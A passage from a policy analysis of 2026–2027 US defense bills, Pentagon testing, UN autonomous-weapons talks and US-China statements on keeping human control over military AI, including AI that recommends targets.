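Congress could settle the question of scope itself. According to Lawfare, most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year to set policy for the armed forces. Some provisions of the 2026 act, enacted in December 2025, already cover frontier AI. Two that LawAI, a legal research group, highlights require the Pentagon to set up a steering committee of senior officials to make policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, and to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses. Both requirements apply whether or not the model is part of a weapon.

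For 2027, the House Armed Services Committee wanted the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. Its proposal calls for guidelines on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, including systems that develop targets or match weapons to them. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". Clark said planners used to propose a way to destroy a target that somebody had already chosen, but now ask AI which targets to attack and what to attack them with. A conventional planning staff has many specialists who check each other, but it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its answer.

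By contrast, the Senate Armed Services Committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced two days before the committee finished its work. The Republican majority accepted the language, perhaps because it also tells the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" comes from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The table compares how far the main provisions of the two committees' versions would reach.

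| Provision | Version | Would it cover autonomous weapons? | Would it cover software that only advises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for AI that plans operations or recommends targets | House | Only their planning and targeting software | Yes |
| The directive's senior review, written into law | Senate | Yes | No |
| Appropriate human judgment in planning attacks | Senate | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on AI deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Senate | Yes | No, so AI could still suggest nuclear targets |
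| Repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses | Senate | Yes | Apparently, since it tracks AI systems in general |

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a separate bill that would also ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons. A stand-alone Senate bill is narrower because it repeats the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system and so has the same limits.

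Advocacy groups mostly backed the Senate approach. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco praised the review of AI models and the repository. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress in October to put strong safeguards in the final bill.

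NOTUS objects that the Senate text doesn't explain what human judgment would look like. According to Arms Control Today, the text does require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. But these are features of the machine, and a system could have all of them while an officer approved ten targets a minute. Developers may also struggle to record a language model's logic if Clark is right that these models are hard to understand.

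The Pentagon's operational testing office would do most of the enforcement, and it would have to ensure that systems work against enemies who adapt. The department proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds in the same year. Congress can write a testing duty into law, but the duty will have little effect unless Congress also funds the testers.

Laws have shortened the lag in doctrine when they changed careers or organizations, and the best example is the 1926 law that reserved carrier commands for officers with aviation qualifications. The nearest equivalent in the 2027 bill is a new command for robotics and autonomous systems, whose duties would include developing doctrine. Arms Control Today describes the command as mandatory, but the Senate Armed Services Committee says in its summary that the bill only permits it. A mandate would assign the job of writing the manual for small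 drones, which no single branch has to do now, while permission leaves that decision to the defense secretary. Hegseth's schedule for the command includes no date for doctrine.

The incident repository also has good historical support. American submarine crews used patrol reports to pass on what they learned, whereas Central Command restricted access to its interviews after the Minab strike. A repository would help only if doctrine writers could read it and officers reported failures honestly. The Army's long attachment to the Shadow drone suggests that many would not, because officers advanced by reporting success. Reports of near misses may be the easiest to collect, since nobody has to explain a death.

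Congress has also asked for reports on finished reviews. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the compromise text of the 2025 bill required a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, after Pentagon officials declined to say which weapons had gone through senior review. The first report was due by the end of 2025. Like the notices of waivers, these reports cover only weapons.

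The 2027 bill was close to becoming law in early December. The House committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk, and the Senate committee finished on 10 June. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's was still at the committee stage, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a single text for both chambers, is dated 8 December and did not yet have a bill number. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it. The June provisions may not match the final law, because negotiators often drop or soften what only one chamber wanted.

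The bill's size makes such changes easy to miss. The December text also includes a water projects act and a forestry act. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists floor amendments to the House's earlier version, including one about the flies that Mexico uses against a cattle parasite, which its sponsor did not offer. Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year, so a provision on AI has a good chance of reaching a vote and can be corrected a year later. But few members would vote against the whole bill over a weakened rule on targeting software.

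### Reviews triggered by what a system can do

A rule that depends on what a system does and how it performs would not need a new edition for each new kind of product. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, proposed such a rule. Lushenko, who also ran the war college surveys, and the others would require extra oversight when a military system meets two conditions:

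- It needs machine learning to function, in a way that brings risks specific to AI, such as misidentifying targets or getting worse in unfamiliar surroundings.
- The machine learning contributes to decisions or advice on the use of lethal force, with some autonomy, whether or not a person oversees it.

The second condition covers a language model that ranks targets for an officer, so this proposal would apply to frontier AI as well as weapons. It would exclude older weapons, such as the Harpy, whose simple tracking functions behave predictably. The directive, by contrast, covers weapons like the Harpy and excludes the language model.

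The first condition is supposed to identify which systems deserve extra testing, but officials would often need to test a system to find out whether it misidentifies targets. They would probably have to assume that any system with a neural network has such risks. The trigger would then depend on the technology and its use, and test results would matter only afterward.

A review trigger based on test results would need thresholds. The Pentagon could keep a fixed set of targeting problems, including some with outdated records like the one behind the Minab strike, and testers would run every new model on them before a headquarters could use it. A review would follow if the model made more errors than the old one or could do a new job that nobody had approved it for. The assessment method that Congress ordered in the 2026 act would be a natural place for such a test.

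A review each time the length of tasks that models can complete doubles would answer Rounds better than reviews on a fixed schedule. At the growth rates that METR estimated, these reviews would take place about two or three times a year, and more or less often as the technology sped up or slowed down. The Joint Staff couldn't revise a manual that often, but testers could rerun a set of problems and ask for new doctrine only when the results showed a need for it.

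The directive's rule on substantial changes is already a trigger of this kind, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the directive doesn't define "substantial" or say how often testers should re-examine a model that keeps learning. With a numerical threshold, the program office that wants an update would no longer decide whether it is substantial.

The strongest objection is that tests can miss important failures. AI models often do much worse outside the conditions they trained on, so a targeting model that learned from vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. Suppliers could also tune a model to a fixed set of test problems. Testers would have to change the problems often and keep some secret, which requires staff the testing office has been losing.

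Good tests don't help if nobody has to act on the results. The Army had seen Patriot's classification errors before 2003, and British tank officers explained away the results of their exercises in the 1930s. The historical evidence supports the review threshold more than the test, provided that officials set the threshold in advance and suspend the system's use when it is crossed until the review is done. Kuo's critics at the Australian Army's research center suggested much the same for new equipment.

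Simmons-Edler and colleagues would prohibit some uses of AI whatever the test results. They would ban AI that makes nuclear launch decisions and ban or tightly limit AI that advises on nuclear strategy, which goes further than the Senate bill. They would also ban AI that gives orders to soldiers. The officers in Lushenko's survey supported that kind of "minotaur warfare" more than the alternatives, so this ban would meet resistance from the people it is meant to protect.

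### The UN talks

Countries have been discussing possible international limits on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the military powers that opposed negotiating a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers such weapons.

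The conference instead gave its group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only afterward whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Swiss officials, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

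Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counts 98 states in favor, though Jurist describes that figure as including states that were only open to negotiations. Under a consensus rule, a state outside that group could block the protocol regardless of how many support it.

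Whatever the experts draft will probably apply only to weapons. Lundgren and Wood report that earlier in 2026 the experts agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that resembles the American one. It covers systems that attack "without intervention by a human being operating the system", so it would not include software whose suggestions an officer approves. Lundgren and Wood think the definition is too broad in one respect, because a weapon designed to shoot down missiles can also kill people when the debris falls on a town.

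A treaty addresses a country's fear that if it restrains itself, it will fall behind a rival that does not. The 1930 submarine treaty suggests that this can work for a time, since the US Navy trained within its limits until the war with Japan. But the case offers no evidence that a treaty makes doctrine more current, and the treaty left crews untrained for the mission they were then given.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would prefer a standing international forum that revises technical standards as the technology changes. Membership would be voluntary, and each government would test its own systems to avoid revealing sensitive details. The forum could cover advisory AI because it would not depend on the UN definition. But rivals have little reason to share the failures that would improve the standards. China is reportedly training soldiers to exploit flaws in enemy algorithms, and a record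 of those flaws would help those soldiers.

### What Washington and Beijing said

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the United States and China should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. However, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

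Bessent's version would probably cover more than the UN draft, because it concerns decisions made with AI, not only weapons. It would apply to an officer who uses a language model to choose targets. But an officer who approves a target list with one click would also count as "involved", and neither government has said how the other could check compliance.

Even so, a written version of the promise could be useful, because a remark by a Treasury secretary gives neither army anything new to teach. Zisk found that officers revise their plans when a rival's doctrine threatens them, and Chinese military writers already describe human review as a delay to exploit. If both governments put the promise in their doctrine, American officers would have one less argument for cutting the time people spend checking targets.
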